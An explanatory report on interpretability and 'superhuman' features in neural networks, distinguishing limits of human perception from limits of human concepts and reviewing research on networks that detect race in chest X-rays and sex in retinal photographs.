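# Superhuman features in neural networks: beyond human perception or beyond human concepts

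## What is a feature in a neural network, and when is it superhuman?

A superhuman feature is a real property of an input, such as an image or a text, that a neural network detects more reliably than the best human judges. Neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, can detect properties that people miss for two reasons. Sometimes the signal is too faint or too fine for human senses. Other times people can perceive everything relevant but have no concept that groups the cases as the network does. The difference affects how far people can check the work of AI systems. If they cannot confirm what a network has detected, they have to trust its output or look for an indirect test.

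Programmers choose a neural network's layout, and a training procedure then adjusts its weights, a very large set of numbers, until its outputs on a collection of examples are mostly right. This method works well, but because nobody writes the network's rules by hand, its users know little about what it has learned. Chris Olah, then a research scientist at Google, wrote in *Understanding the inner workings of neural networks* (2018) that networks could recognise images far more accurately than any program people write directly, yet nobody really knew how they decide whether a picture shows a retriever, a beagle or a German shepherd. Interpretability is the field that studies how networks make such decisions.

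### Units and activations

A neural network computes in layers, each containing many neurons. In a typical image network, a neuron takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results. It passes on the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The number it passes on is its activation, or how strongly it "fires" on a given input. As *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) explains, an image network runs the same detector at every position in a picture. A single photograph therefore produces a grid of activations for each detector, and the high values show where the pattern occurs.

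Researchers also study directions, which are fixed weighted sums of the activations of neurons in a layer. If a layer has N neurons, its activations on an input x form a list of N numbers, f(x). A direction is a list of N weights, u, one for each neuron. Its response to x is the dot product f(x)·u, which multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. A single neuron is a direction with a weight of one on that neuron and zero on all the others. In this report, "unit" means either a neuron or a direction.

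Directions matter because some neurons appear to respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation by showing that very small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Using the extra directions causes interference, because the presence of one feature looks like a slight presence of its neighbours. This interference does little harm as long as each feature is rare. In one two-dimensional network, the directions of five features formed a pentagon once each feature was absent 90% of the time.

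A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rebuild the first network's activations from a much longer list of directions, only a few of which can be active on any one input. They hope each direction will respond to a single thing.

Researchers disagree about how much large networks need this treatment. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the plain neurons of a language model do as well as a sparse autoencoder at describing its computation with few parts. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, but concedes that the figure depends on the threshold for what counts as one thing. Researchers at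 the AI company Anthropic still called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool in the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*. The definitions below apply to both neurons and sparse autoencoder features.

### How researchers find out what a unit responds to

Much of the method comes from work on InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. The usual first step is to run many images through the network and look at those that activate the unit most. A second technique, feature visualisation, starts from a noisy picture and gradually changes it to raise the unit's activation. Olah explained the advantage in the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. Photographs that activate a unit may have things in common by coincidence, whereas everything in the constructed picture is there because it helped activate the unit.

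The researcher uses this material to propose a label, which describes in words what the unit responds to. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed the label "dog head, at any angle" for one unit in InceptionV1.

The label then has to predict something. Olah and colleagues tested units they had labelled as curve detectors by drawing artificial curves with different orientations, curvatures and backgrounds. The units fired near the orientation that the label predicted and did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers rotated a picture that excited one unit, that unit gradually stopped firing and the unit for the next orientation began firing. Volunteers can make such predictions too, even without a label. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) describes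 a test in which participants see nine images that excite a unit strongly and nine that excite it least, then choose which of two new images also excites it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants can do well without being able to say what the pattern is.

Last, the researcher looks at what the unit does for the rest of the network, both by reading the weights and by changing the unit, for instance switching it off, and watching the output. From the weights, Olah found that the dog-head unit combines two pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right, which suppress each other at every step. Such evidence can correct a label based on the inputs alone. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a language model that pushes the output towards the word "John", both for the author of the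 fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. An automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

Sometimes no label seems to fit a unit. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues described one that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they ruled out a subtle shared feature. Six years later Cammarata, a co-author of that article, decided that there was one. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now reads the unit as a detector of pointy objects, which also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. A later revision of Cammarata's essay, which Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* mentions, still describes the unit as detecting cats and cars, and treats a V shape as their common feature. The images that don't activate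 the unit are better evidence here than the neatness of the label, because it is easy to find a common thread in pictures one has already seen. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture.

When the images that activate a neuron have nothing obvious in common, it is hard to tell what the neuron represents. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which used one language model to label the neurons of another, suggests that such neurons could represent many distinct concepts, or single concepts that humans do not understand or have words for.

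### Two breeds of dog

Suppose a network that names dog breeds from photographs has a unit that fires strongly for Alaskan malamutes and hardly at all for Siberian huskies. The two breeds look so similar that most people do little better than guess which is which, but the unit is usually right.

The *target* is what the network's output is about, here the breed of the dog. The *cue* is whatever in the photograph indicates the breed, which might be the colour of the eyes, the set of the ears, or some relation between the two. The *ground truth* is a record of the right answer obtained independently of the network, such as a pedigree certificate or a DNA test. A unit's *feature* is the property of the input that it responds to. Here it must be a cue or a mixture of cues, because the unit receives only pixels, not the certificate. People can therefore know that the unit tracks the breed without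 knowing what it responds to.

A *concept* is a way of grouping cases that its holder can apply to new cases and use in reasoning. It does not need a name. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives the example of the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water, which everybody recognises but English has no good word for. Words can also be too coarse. The network in that article has several units that one would label "floppy ear", but they appear to differ in the droopiness, length and surroundings of the ears they respond to most. The article also raises the possibility of abstractions so alien to people that natural language could not describe them at all.

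People can also gain a concept by studying a network. InceptionV1 contains units that fire where fine texture meets a smooth area, which helps the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Olah had never heard anyone predict such a detector, but the idea is simple once explained. He also says he learned things about classifying dogs from these models.

Some definitions of "feature" exclude what people fail to understand. Klindt and colleagues adopt a working definition that rests on what humans can discern, and *Curve Detectors*, an article on the curve units, describes meaningful features as tracking "articulable properties of images". Both definitions work well for studying units that people can interpret, but they would rule out superhuman features from the start, because a property that no human can discern or articulate would not count.

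Elhage and colleagues saw this difficulty and considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which would put arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car" on the same footing as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which would exclude, say, a chemical structure that AlphaFold, the program that predicts how proteins fold, had discovered but chemists did not yet understand. They leaned towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably devote a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular. The plainer definition used here, the property that a unit responds to, also doesn't require humans to understand the property.

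A feature isn't necessarily worth having. A *spurious feature* is a response that reflects noise, or a coincidence in the data that doesn't hold elsewhere. Suppose that most of the malamute photographs came from dog shows and most of the husky photographs from people's gardens. A unit that fires for the carpet of a show ring would then separate the breeds very well without detecting anything about the dogs themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes a similar case in a real classifier. The network told woks from frying pans partly by their shape and partly by the food around them. Noodles counted in favour of a wok, and adding noodles to the corner of the image fooled the network 45% of the time.

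### What "superhuman" requires

The malamute unit is superhuman only if the difference it picks up is real, the unit still tracks that difference in new data, and the best human judges do worse.

Showing that the difference is real requires a ground truth that is independent of both the human judges and the network. If volunteers supplied the breed names by looking at the photographs, a unit that detects more than they do is marked wrong whenever it correctly disagrees with them. Pedigrees or DNA tests avoid this problem for breeds, but many interesting targets have no equivalent record or test.

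New data means photographs from other kennels, cameras and countries, where accidental patterns in the first collection no longer apply. The network should be compared with breeders and show judges, because most people have never tried to tell these breeds apart. These experts should see the same photographs as the network. Judges usually walk around the living dog, so a small picture puts them at a disadvantage. They should have time to look, and perhaps some practice with feedback, since the network had thousands of labelled examples.

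Now suppose the unit sorts 95% of a thousand test photographs correctly and the best judges sort 85%. The unit could still be responding to the carpet, even though its score looks superhuman. Researchers normally take test photographs from the same collection as the training photographs, so both sets include the dog shows and the gardens, and a unit that has learned to detect carpets will score as well as one that has learned to detect dogs. The score measures how often the response matches the target, not which cue produces the response.

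Choosing the best unit from many can also mislead, especially when the test is small. Suppose a thousand units have nothing to do with breed, so that each unit's answer for a photograph is in effect a coin toss. On a test of 20 photographs, about 21 of those units will get at least 15 right by chance. A researcher who searches the whole network for its best malamute detector and reports its score on the same 20 photographs may well have found one of these units. New photographs from the same source would be enough to reveal this error, but not the carpet problem.

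Labels, like scores, can depend on the dataset. According to Shone and Dunlap, one reason researchers turned away from neurons was an earlier finding that the explanation of a neuron changes with the dataset. Adding datasets helps, up to a point. Olah worries that testing covers only the cases that are in the datasets or that somebody thought to try, so a system may do the right thing for the wrong reasons without anyone noticing.

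Suppose, though, that the malamute unit passes. It stays accurate on photographs from every available source, DNA tests confirm its results, and it outperforms the world's best show judges, but nobody knows what it responds to. It may respond to a variation in the coat too slight for the eye to register, in which case raising the contrast might let the judges see it. Or it may respond to some relation between the ears, muzzle and eyes, all of them visible, that no breeder has ever treated as a single trait. Extra contrast would not help the judges then. They would have to learn a new way of sorting dogs, if they can, or rely on a unit they do not understand. When people cannot confirm what a unit detects, is the obstacle in their senses or in their concepts, and how much does the answer change what they can do about it?

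## How does a limit of human perception differ from a limit of human concepts?

Let x be an input, such as a photograph, and let p(x) be everything a person perceives by looking at it normally. p(x) excludes whatever is too faint, fine or brief for the senses. Let f(x) be a feature, which for simplicity is either present or absent.

In a pure perceptual gap, p(x) does not determine f(x). Some pairs of inputs seem alike to the person, although one has the feature and the other lacks it. The person can reason only from p(x), so they will give both inputs the same answer and get one wrong. A better input can help the person tell the two apart, but expertise and patience cannot.

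In a pure conceptual gap, p(x) does determine f(x). Some rule g gives the right answer from what the person already perceives, so f(x) = g(p(x)) for every input. The person fails because they have no concept that sorts the cases as g does, and a sharper picture would not help.

A real gap between a network and human experts rarely has only one cause, but one can still ask how much of it is perceptual. Suppose again that a network sorts 95% of malamutes and huskies correctly and the best show judges sort 85%. Suppose also that a perfect reasoner, given only what the judges' eyes take in, would sort 88%. The judges then lose three points by failing to use information they see, and the other seven because their eyes miss information the network receives. Nobody can measure the reasoner's score directly, but researchers could estimate a minimum for it by training a second network on photographs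 blurred to the limits of human sight.

### Two units on a grid

Suppose unit A fires when the left half of an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares is 0.3% brighter than the right, for example 1,003 against 1,000. If the eye cannot detect so small a difference, the grid looks uniformly grey. A program can exaggerate the difference by subtracting the average brightness, 1,001.5, from every square, multiplying the result by 100 and adding the average back. The left half then has a brightness of 1,151.5 and the right half 851.5. Anyone can now see that the left half is brighter and confirm that unit A fired correctly, without learning a new concept.

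Unit B looks at a grid whose squares are all plainly black or white. Each square has a weight, and the weights follow no pattern: perhaps 0.83 for the top left corner, −1.27 for the square beside it and 0.05 for the next. B adds up the weights of the white squares and fires if the total passes a threshold θ. In symbols, it fires when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₄x₆₄ > θ,

where xᵢ is 1 if square i is white and 0 if it is black.

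A person can see everything that B uses, and magnifying the grid reveals nothing more. But the grids that make B fire have no shape or symmetry in common. Someone who studied ten of them, picked at random, would have little idea which new grids would also make B fire. Feature visualisation would produce a grid that is white wherever the weight is positive, which would look like random speckle.

People have no concept that matches B's irregular weights, but they do have concepts for some features that use the same arithmetic. For example, if every weight on the left were 1, every weight on the right were −1 and the threshold were zero, the formula would mean "more white squares on the left than on the right".

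### Seeing more shades than one has concepts for

Even when no machine is involved, people perceive things they lack concepts for. Philosophers discuss this as nonconceptual content. The central idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003), is that a mental state can represent the world in ways that its owner lacks the concepts to specify. Gareth Evans, who introduced the term, asked in 1982 whether anybody really has as many colour concepts as shades they can tell apart. Christopher Peacocke and others developed the point into an argument: someone who is not a colour expert can see that two chips of nearly the same red differ, but will judge both to be simply red.

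John McDowell replied in 1994 that this person does have a concept for each shade. While looking at a chip, they can think "that shade", a concept exactly as fine-grained as what they see. McDowell accepted that this counts as a concept only if the person can still recognise the shade after the chip has gone, even if only for a short time.

People seem to be bad at recognising a shade they have seen before. Papineau (2015), in *Can We Really See a Million Colours?*, explains that people can tell apart well over a million coloured surfaces when they see them side by side. When they see them one after another, most observers can reliably judge only a few dozen to be the same or different. Kelly (2001), in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*, defends McDowell's condition that someone with a concept of a shade or shape must be able to recognise it again. Kelly imagines a subject who always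 distinguishes a triangle from a square but, when shown the same triangle ten more times, says only five times that it is the shape from before. Kelly thinks nobody would credit this person with a concept of "that shape". If Kelly is right, people see far more shades than they have concepts for.

Papineau rejects this debate's premise that people perceive a million shades. He suggests that they may have only about a hundred different responses to surfaces they see singly (the number is illustrative), along with a separate ability to notice that two neighbouring surfaces differ. This matters for the definition of p(x), because a person may take in more from two chips together than from each chip alone. An apparent lack of concepts could then be a perceptual limit that a side-by-side display would remove.

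Even if Evans was right, people can grasp shades much more easily than what makes unit B fire. Similar shades look similar, so someone who thinks "that shade" has a fair idea which other chips would count. Someone who points at a grid that makes B fire and thinks "that pattern" picks out one grid, but gets no clue about which other grids make B fire.

### Is it enough to have the formula?

Anyone given B's 64 weights and its threshold can add the weights of the white squares by hand and work out whether B will fire on any grid. They can also draw simple conclusions, such as that changing a square with a positive weight from black to white can never switch B off. Since they can sort new grids and reason about them, they have at least the beginnings of a concept.

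Kelly quotes a passage in which McDowell contrasts remembering the colour of a rose with thinking of it only as the colour of the rose one saw on a certain occasion. The person with the formula likewise knows B's feature only by a description. They can't spot it in a grid without calculating, and they can't connect it with anything else they know.

Conversely, people can apply a rule without having the concepts needed to state it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of grammar. On the view associated with Noam Chomsky, speakers have tacit knowledge of rules that linguists state in concepts most speakers lack. Speakers use these rules all the time, but the rules remain isolated from the rest of their beliefs. Similarly, with enough practice and feedback, someone might learn to sort B's grids by feel and still be unable to reason about what they were sorting.

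Interpretability research gives another reason not to equate the formula with the concept. Researchers who have a network's weights have the formula for every unit in it. If having the formula meant having the concept, a network whose weights are public could not contain a feature beyond human concepts. But researchers can have the formulas without understanding what they compute. Olah told 80,000 Hours in 2021 that the largest circuit his field had carefully understood contained about 50,000 weights, when the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

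The formula does change the obstacle, though, because the person now knows what to calculate and needs only the time to do it. People can fail for lack of time or computing power even when their senses and concepts are adequate. For example, a unit might fire when a picture made of a million black and white squares contains an odd number of white ones. People can see the squares and know what "odd" means, but checking one square per second would take more than eleven days.

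Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They say superhuman ability can come from computing power alone, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, or knowledge that people do not yet have. Early chess engines, for instance, used human knowledge of the game and were strong because they could examine an enormous number of variations. A good player who followed one of those variations move by move would usually find nothing strange in it.

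### Can tools make unthinkable thoughts thinkable?

The comparison between senses and concepts is older than modern neural networks. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics*, the mathematician Richard Hamming (1980) observed that dogs can smell and hear things that people cannot, and asked why it should be surprising if there are also thoughts that people cannot think. He suggested that evolution might have blocked some directions of thought. A speaker who introduced Hamming's talk *You and Your Research* remembered him extending the comparison to the thoughts of computers.

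Bret Victor, a designer of computer interfaces, answered Hamming in a 2013 talk called *Media for Thinking the Unthinkable*. Victor pointed out that people know about sounds they can't hear because they have built instruments. A microphone and an oscilloscope, for example, turn ultrasound into a line on a screen. He argued that tools could likewise adapt unthinkable thoughts to human minds. Olah (2015) quoted this reply at length in *Visualizing Representations*, and in the 80,000 Hours interview he called it "a really deep analogy" to interpretability. Olah hoped that AI systems could teach people their abstractions or even serve as the thinking tools themselves, although he accepted that some systems might become too alien to understand.

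The oscilloscope analogy fits unit A better than unit B. An oscilloscope helps by converting ultrasound into a shape, which people already know how to read, and unit A calls for that kind of help. With unit B, people can already see the whole signal without an instrument. Olah noticed a related difficulty in 2015. He wrote that microscopes work because small things have much the same visual structure as large ones, so people can understand them by ordinary sight. Forcing other kinds of data into a picture usually destroys most of the information in them, much as reducing a photograph to its average colour would.

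A redrawn grid could do for unit B's feature what an oscilloscope does for ultrasound. In the new grid, the area of each square is proportional to the absolute value of its weight, and black and white are swapped in every square whose weight is negative. B then fires exactly when the total white area passes a fixed amount. People have a concept of total area, and except in close cases they could judge by eye whether B should fire. With a lamp wired to B, they would only see the unit's answer and would have to trust it. The redrawn grid would not teach them to see B's feature in the original grid, just as an oscilloscope does not teach anyone to hear ultrasound.

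So Victor's reply holds for B only because B is a single weighted sum of things people can see. A unit deep inside a network takes the activations of other units as its inputs. The same redrawing would produce patches that stand for those other units, and the picture would explain very little if nobody knew what those units respond to. Even for B, the display shows that a total has passed a threshold but not why that total should matter.

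In 2015, Olah proposed using what the network has already done to simplify the data. One example was a map of Wikipedia. A network trained to predict the words in a passage had given every article a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar articles. A second program then placed a sample of the articles on a flat page, keeping neighbours together. Sport, music and films formed large clusters, and tennis had its own area within sport. Olah also pointed out that position on such a map explains nothing by itself. The axes have no real meaning, and readers need to see which article each point stands for. People can read the map because they already understand the articles. If they had no concept for what the articles in a cluster shared, they would see the cluster but not know what it was.

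*Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017) argues for interfaces that let people work directly with a model's internal representations as new tools for reasoning. The aim is to change what the user can think, which is closer to teaching than to translation. There is some reason to expect that people can acquire concepts this way. One argument for nonconceptual content is that people learn many concepts from what they perceive, which would be circular if they needed those concepts to perceive it.

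It is unclear how far this can go. In a later talk, *The Humane Representation of Thought*, Victor credits externalising thought with much of the intellectual progress of the past 2,000 years. Wolpert (2022) is far more pessimistic in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, where he calls human language "horribly limited" and asks whether mathematics, which people ultimately formulate in language, is limited too. Past successes can't settle the question, because they include only the thoughts that people managed to think. Hamming retells a parable by the physicist Arthur Eddington that illustrates this problem. Some men fished with a net, examined their catch and concluded that there was a minimum size for fish in the sea.

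### Why real cases are mixed

A feature can be beyond both perception and concepts. If one of B's grids were printed in two greys that differ by 0.3%, raising the contrast would reveal the squares but leave the viewer as puzzled as before. With a real photograph, such puzzlement would not be enough to conclude that only a concept is missing, because the researcher may have amplified the wrong thing and left the actual cue invisible.

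People's limits can also differ between the target and the cue. For example, people know what a patient's sex is (the target), even if they cannot say what reveals it in a photograph of the retina (the cue). The table adds several other cases, including AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and an imaginary network that monitors engines.

| Target and cue | Do people have a concept for the target? | Can they establish it without the network? | Can they see the cue in the input? | Do they have a concept for the cue? |
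|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breed, from a very slight variation in the coat | Yes | Yes, with a DNA test | No | Yes |
| Dog breed, from an unfamiliar relation between ears, muzzle and eyes | Yes | Yes, with a DNA test | Yes | No |
| Race from an X-ray, or sex from a retinal photograph | Yes | Yes, from patient records | Not settled | Not settled |
| The best move in chess, from the position on AlphaZero's board | Yes | Sometimes, by analysing the game | Yes | Not always |
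| A type of engine wear that no engineer has described, from a rise in temperature | No | Not yet | Yes | Yes |

The engine example is the reverse of the retinal photograph example. Any engineer can read the thermometer and understand a rise in temperature, but the maintenance records have no entry for the fault. If the engineers took the engine apart and looked only for the kinds of wear they knew, they would probably dismiss the warning as a false alarm.

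## How can people check a feature that they cannot see?

Researchers can use an independent record to confirm that a network gives the right answers, but the record does not show which cue the network uses. To find the cue, they can remove part of the input and see whether the network still succeeds, or exaggerate the features it responds to until people can see them. They can then measure the differences these tests suggest and teach people to look for them. Researchers have tried all of these methods on medical images, from which networks can predict facts about patients that doctors did not expect an image to reveal.

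### Race in medical images

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' race from X-rays and other scans. They used patients' self-reported race as the ground truth, and they treat race as a social category rather than a biological one. The largest tests used three American collections of chest X-rays, each from more than 50,000 patients.

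They measured success by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has a trait than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a network that always ranks the two correctly gets 1.

The networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, except for breast X-rays, where they scored 0.81. Networks trained on one collection of chest X-rays still scored 0.96 to 0.98 at identifying Black patients in the other two, so they had not just learned the quirks of one hospital.

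Gichoya and colleagues report no test of radiologists on the same images. They rely on a widespread belief in the profession that the task is almost impossible. A later paper, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, supports this belief. It compares a chest X-ray model with board-certified radiologists and finds that the model picks up significantly more demographic information, including race.

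The obvious explanations did not account for the scores. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave 0.61 at best. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only about 0.65. Networks still did well on X-rays with no sign of disease, and on images from which the researchers had clipped the brightest areas to remove information about bone density. However, a network trained on a sample with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75, a drop the main article doesn't explain. The covariates also include only what had been recorded. Body-mass index, for example, gives little information about where a patient carries fat, which an X-ray may show.

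Next the researchers tried to locate the cue by filtering the images. A low-pass filter blurs an image, keeping the broad shading and discarding fine detail, while a high-pass filter leaves only edges and texture. Blurring should destroy a cue that lies in fine texture, and the high-pass filter should destroy one that lies in the overall shape of the chest. Networks trained on filtered images performed well with either filter until the low-pass filter became very severe. They still performed well on high-pass images that the researchers and radiologists could not recognise as X-rays.

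Reducing the resolution gave similar results. The AUC was still above 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels, and the networks did better than chance even at four by four. Sixteen grey squares contain no fine detail, so a person who failed at that size would be missing either slight differences in shade, as with unit A's grid, or a rule for combining the squares, as with unit B's.

Cropping did not help much either. The researchers divided each chest X-ray into nine patches and found that removing any one made little difference. In most cases, a network that received a single patch did almost as well as one that received the whole image. They also covered the regions that saliency maps highlighted, which are the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. The AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above.

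Gichoya and colleagues never isolated a cue. Removing parts of an image works well when the signal is in one place, but here the signal seems to be in many places at once, or there may be several signals.

### Is the signal in the body or in the picture?

An X-ray could reveal race because bodies differ on average between racial groups, for instance in their distribution of fat, muscle and bone. It could also reveal race because hospitals take or process images differently for different groups, perhaps by using portable machines more often for one of them. If American hospitals share these practices, a network that relies on their effects will also pass a test on another American hospital's images.

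Gichoya and colleagues thought the second explanation was unlikely. They point out that all patients in two of their collections went through the same locations and procedures, "presumably independently of race". Networks trained on data from a single hospital or a single type of machine also did well.

Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, gives a reason to doubt that presumption. In two widely used chest X-ray datasets, technical settings for taking and processing the images influenced networks trained to predict race. Lotter attributes part of this influence to biases in the original clinical data. The images of different groups therefore differed slightly in how they were taken or processed, apart from any differences between the patients.

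Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested how well a program could predict self-reported race without any anatomy. For each of 298,827 X-rays, they counted the pixels of each shade of grey and discarded their positions, so no ribs, lungs or heart remained. Their best program still predicted race with an AUC of 0.77, although most scores were below 0.70. A network that saw whole images reached 0.99, so the shade counts contain only some of the signal.

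They also limited some tests to one scanner model and to narrow ranges of voltage and exposure. The programs that used only shades of grey did worse with both settings fixed, but the network given whole images still scored 0.99. This counts against exposure as the main explanation, at least for whole images.

X-ray settings and patients' bodies are hard to separate completely, because larger patients generally need a higher exposure. The cleanest test would change the image while keeping the patient the same. Gichoya and colleagues came close when they tested their networks on CheXphoto, a set of re-photographed and digitised X-rays from one of their collections. The scores dropped, so some of the signal evidently depends on how the image reaches the network. They remained better than chance, and the remaining signal could come from the body or from the settings of the original X-ray.

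In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) froze networks trained to diagnose disease, not to predict race, and trained a small classifier on each network's internal activity to predict race. They used only frontal X-rays because Lotter had found that the view matters. On images from an outside hospital, the AUC for race was 0.623. Cropping every X-ray to a box around the lungs lowered it to 0.593 and barely changed diagnostic performance, which went from 0.742 to 0.738. Blacking out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUC for race further, to 0.566, but diagnostic performance fell to 0.696.

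These networks had never been trained to find race, so their scores are much lower than those of Gichoya and colleagues and can't be used to measure how much racial information an X-ray contains. The effect of cropping was also modest, and it disappeared on images from the hospital that supplied the training data.

Still, it fits with other evidence that much of the signal lies outside the organ of interest. Gichoya and colleagues found that images of everything except the lungs revealed race better than images of the lungs alone. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports that networks could still predict race accurately from heart scans after researchers had removed the heart from the images, and did worse when the images showed little else. The networks responded most to the fat under the skin and to image artefacts, which come from the imaging rather than the patient's body.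 None of this work measures how much each contributes.

### Sex in photographs of the retina

The retina is the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Every ophthalmologist knows landmarks such as the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, the blood vessels that spread from the disc, and the fovea, the small area of sharpest vision. But ophthalmologists knew of no difference between men and women that they could see in a photograph of the retina.

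*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in two groups of new patients. Both groups came from the programmes that had supplied the training photographs, so this was a weaker test than one on outside data.

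To find out which parts of the eye mattered, the researchers made attention maps, which highlight regions of an image. Ophthalmologists who did not know which prediction each map was for reported that the maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc. This evidence is limited because the maps came from separately trained networks that were smaller and less accurate than the ones that scored 0.97. A map also shows only where a cue may be. A bright patch over the optic disc could mean that the disc's size, its colour or the sharpness of its edge matters.

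*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reports a test on photographs from an outside source. The clinicians built their network with an automated tool, without writing code. It reached an AUC of 0.93 and correctly classified 86.5% of new photographs from the original source. On photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, it was right 78.6% of the time. Its accuracy there was 85.4% for eyes with a healthy fovea but only 69.4% for eyes with disease at the fovea.

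Korot and colleagues conclude that the fovea is probably important to the network. The comparison suggests this, but disease may change other parts of the photograph too. They also tested the network on photographs that specialists had rejected because the main structures weren't clear enough. The network still got 77.0% of these right, which the researchers attribute to slight differences in brightness that people probably can't see. If so, at least part of this feature is beyond human perception.

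Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, came closest to finding cues that people could use. They used the network to generate hypotheses, then tested them on eyes that were not in its training data.

In the first phase, a network trained on only a few thousand photographs of healthy eyes had an AUC of 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another.

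In the second phase, the researchers used saliency maps and feature visualisation to look for ideas. For the visualisations, they altered real photographs to push the network's answer towards "male" or "female". The male versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and the edge of the optic disc became sharper. The disc faded in the female versions. The researchers used these pictures to form 14 hypotheses that they could test by measurement, such as that male eyes have more branches in their blood vessels.

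The third phase tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, and nine differences were statistically significant. The fourth phase tested those nine on another 400 photographs, with a correction for having run several tests. Five held up. On average, male eyes had

- a greater total length of blood vessels
- more points where vessels branch or end
- more branches
- more of the upper outer quarter of the retina covered by vessels
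- a darker ring around the optic disc.

The fourth phase was worth doing, because the difference between men and women in the number of branches shrank in the larger sample. It was slightly more than one standard deviation (the usual measure of how much individuals vary) in the small sample, and about a quarter of that in the larger one. Men averaged 351 branches and women 335, so the two groups overlap heavily, and a single count would be weak evidence of a patient's sex.

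Finally, the researchers trained 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Each participant saw pairs of photographs, one of a man's retina and one of a woman's, and had to pick the man's. Before training, both groups scored about 52%, no better than chance. They then spent about 15 minutes on a presentation of the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback. Afterwards, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the others 66.2%. Other researchers have tried to teach chess grandmasters in a comparable way.

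Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with a well-known study of people who sort day-old chicks by sex, in which novices quickly matched professionals after being told what to look for. The ophthalmologists could see blood vessels and had a concept of a branch, but they did not know that the number of branches is related to sex. This part of the gap therefore existed because nobody had thought to count the branches, rather than because people's senses or, in any deep way, their concepts were limited.

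Training on pairs also allows a direct comparison with the network, because a network's AUC is how often it would correctly pick the man from a random pair. People scored about 0.66, and the network that inspired the hypotheses scored 0.66 to 0.73. Delavari and colleagues suggest that people may have learned all they could from this network. This is possible, but similar scores do not show that people and the network use the same cues. It is also unclear how much the explanations contributed, because the experiment had no group that practised with feedback but was not told about the differences.

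The gap between 0.66 and the 0.97 that Poplin and colleagues reached is a larger puzzle. Much of it may come from the amount of data, since they trained on more than 500 times as many photographs. Measurements chosen by people can do somewhat better than 0.66. Korot and colleagues cite a study by Yamashita and colleagues that reached 0.78 using features such as the angles of vessels. But Yamashita's team had 111 photographs and tested about 40 measurements without correcting for the number of tests, a practice that Delavari and colleagues criticise. Ipek Oruç, who led the Delavari study, told Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute that more differences remain to be discovered. Oruç's team has since used similar methods to look for differences between men and women in how diabetes damages the retina, as the institute reports in *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes related blindness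 risk prevention* (2026).

### Signals that a tiny change can reverse

An adversarial example is an input altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network get it wrong. For example, the network may label a photograph a cat when it still looks like a dog to people. Researchers had mostly treated such errors as aberrations. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of them come from real patterns in the data that people overlook.

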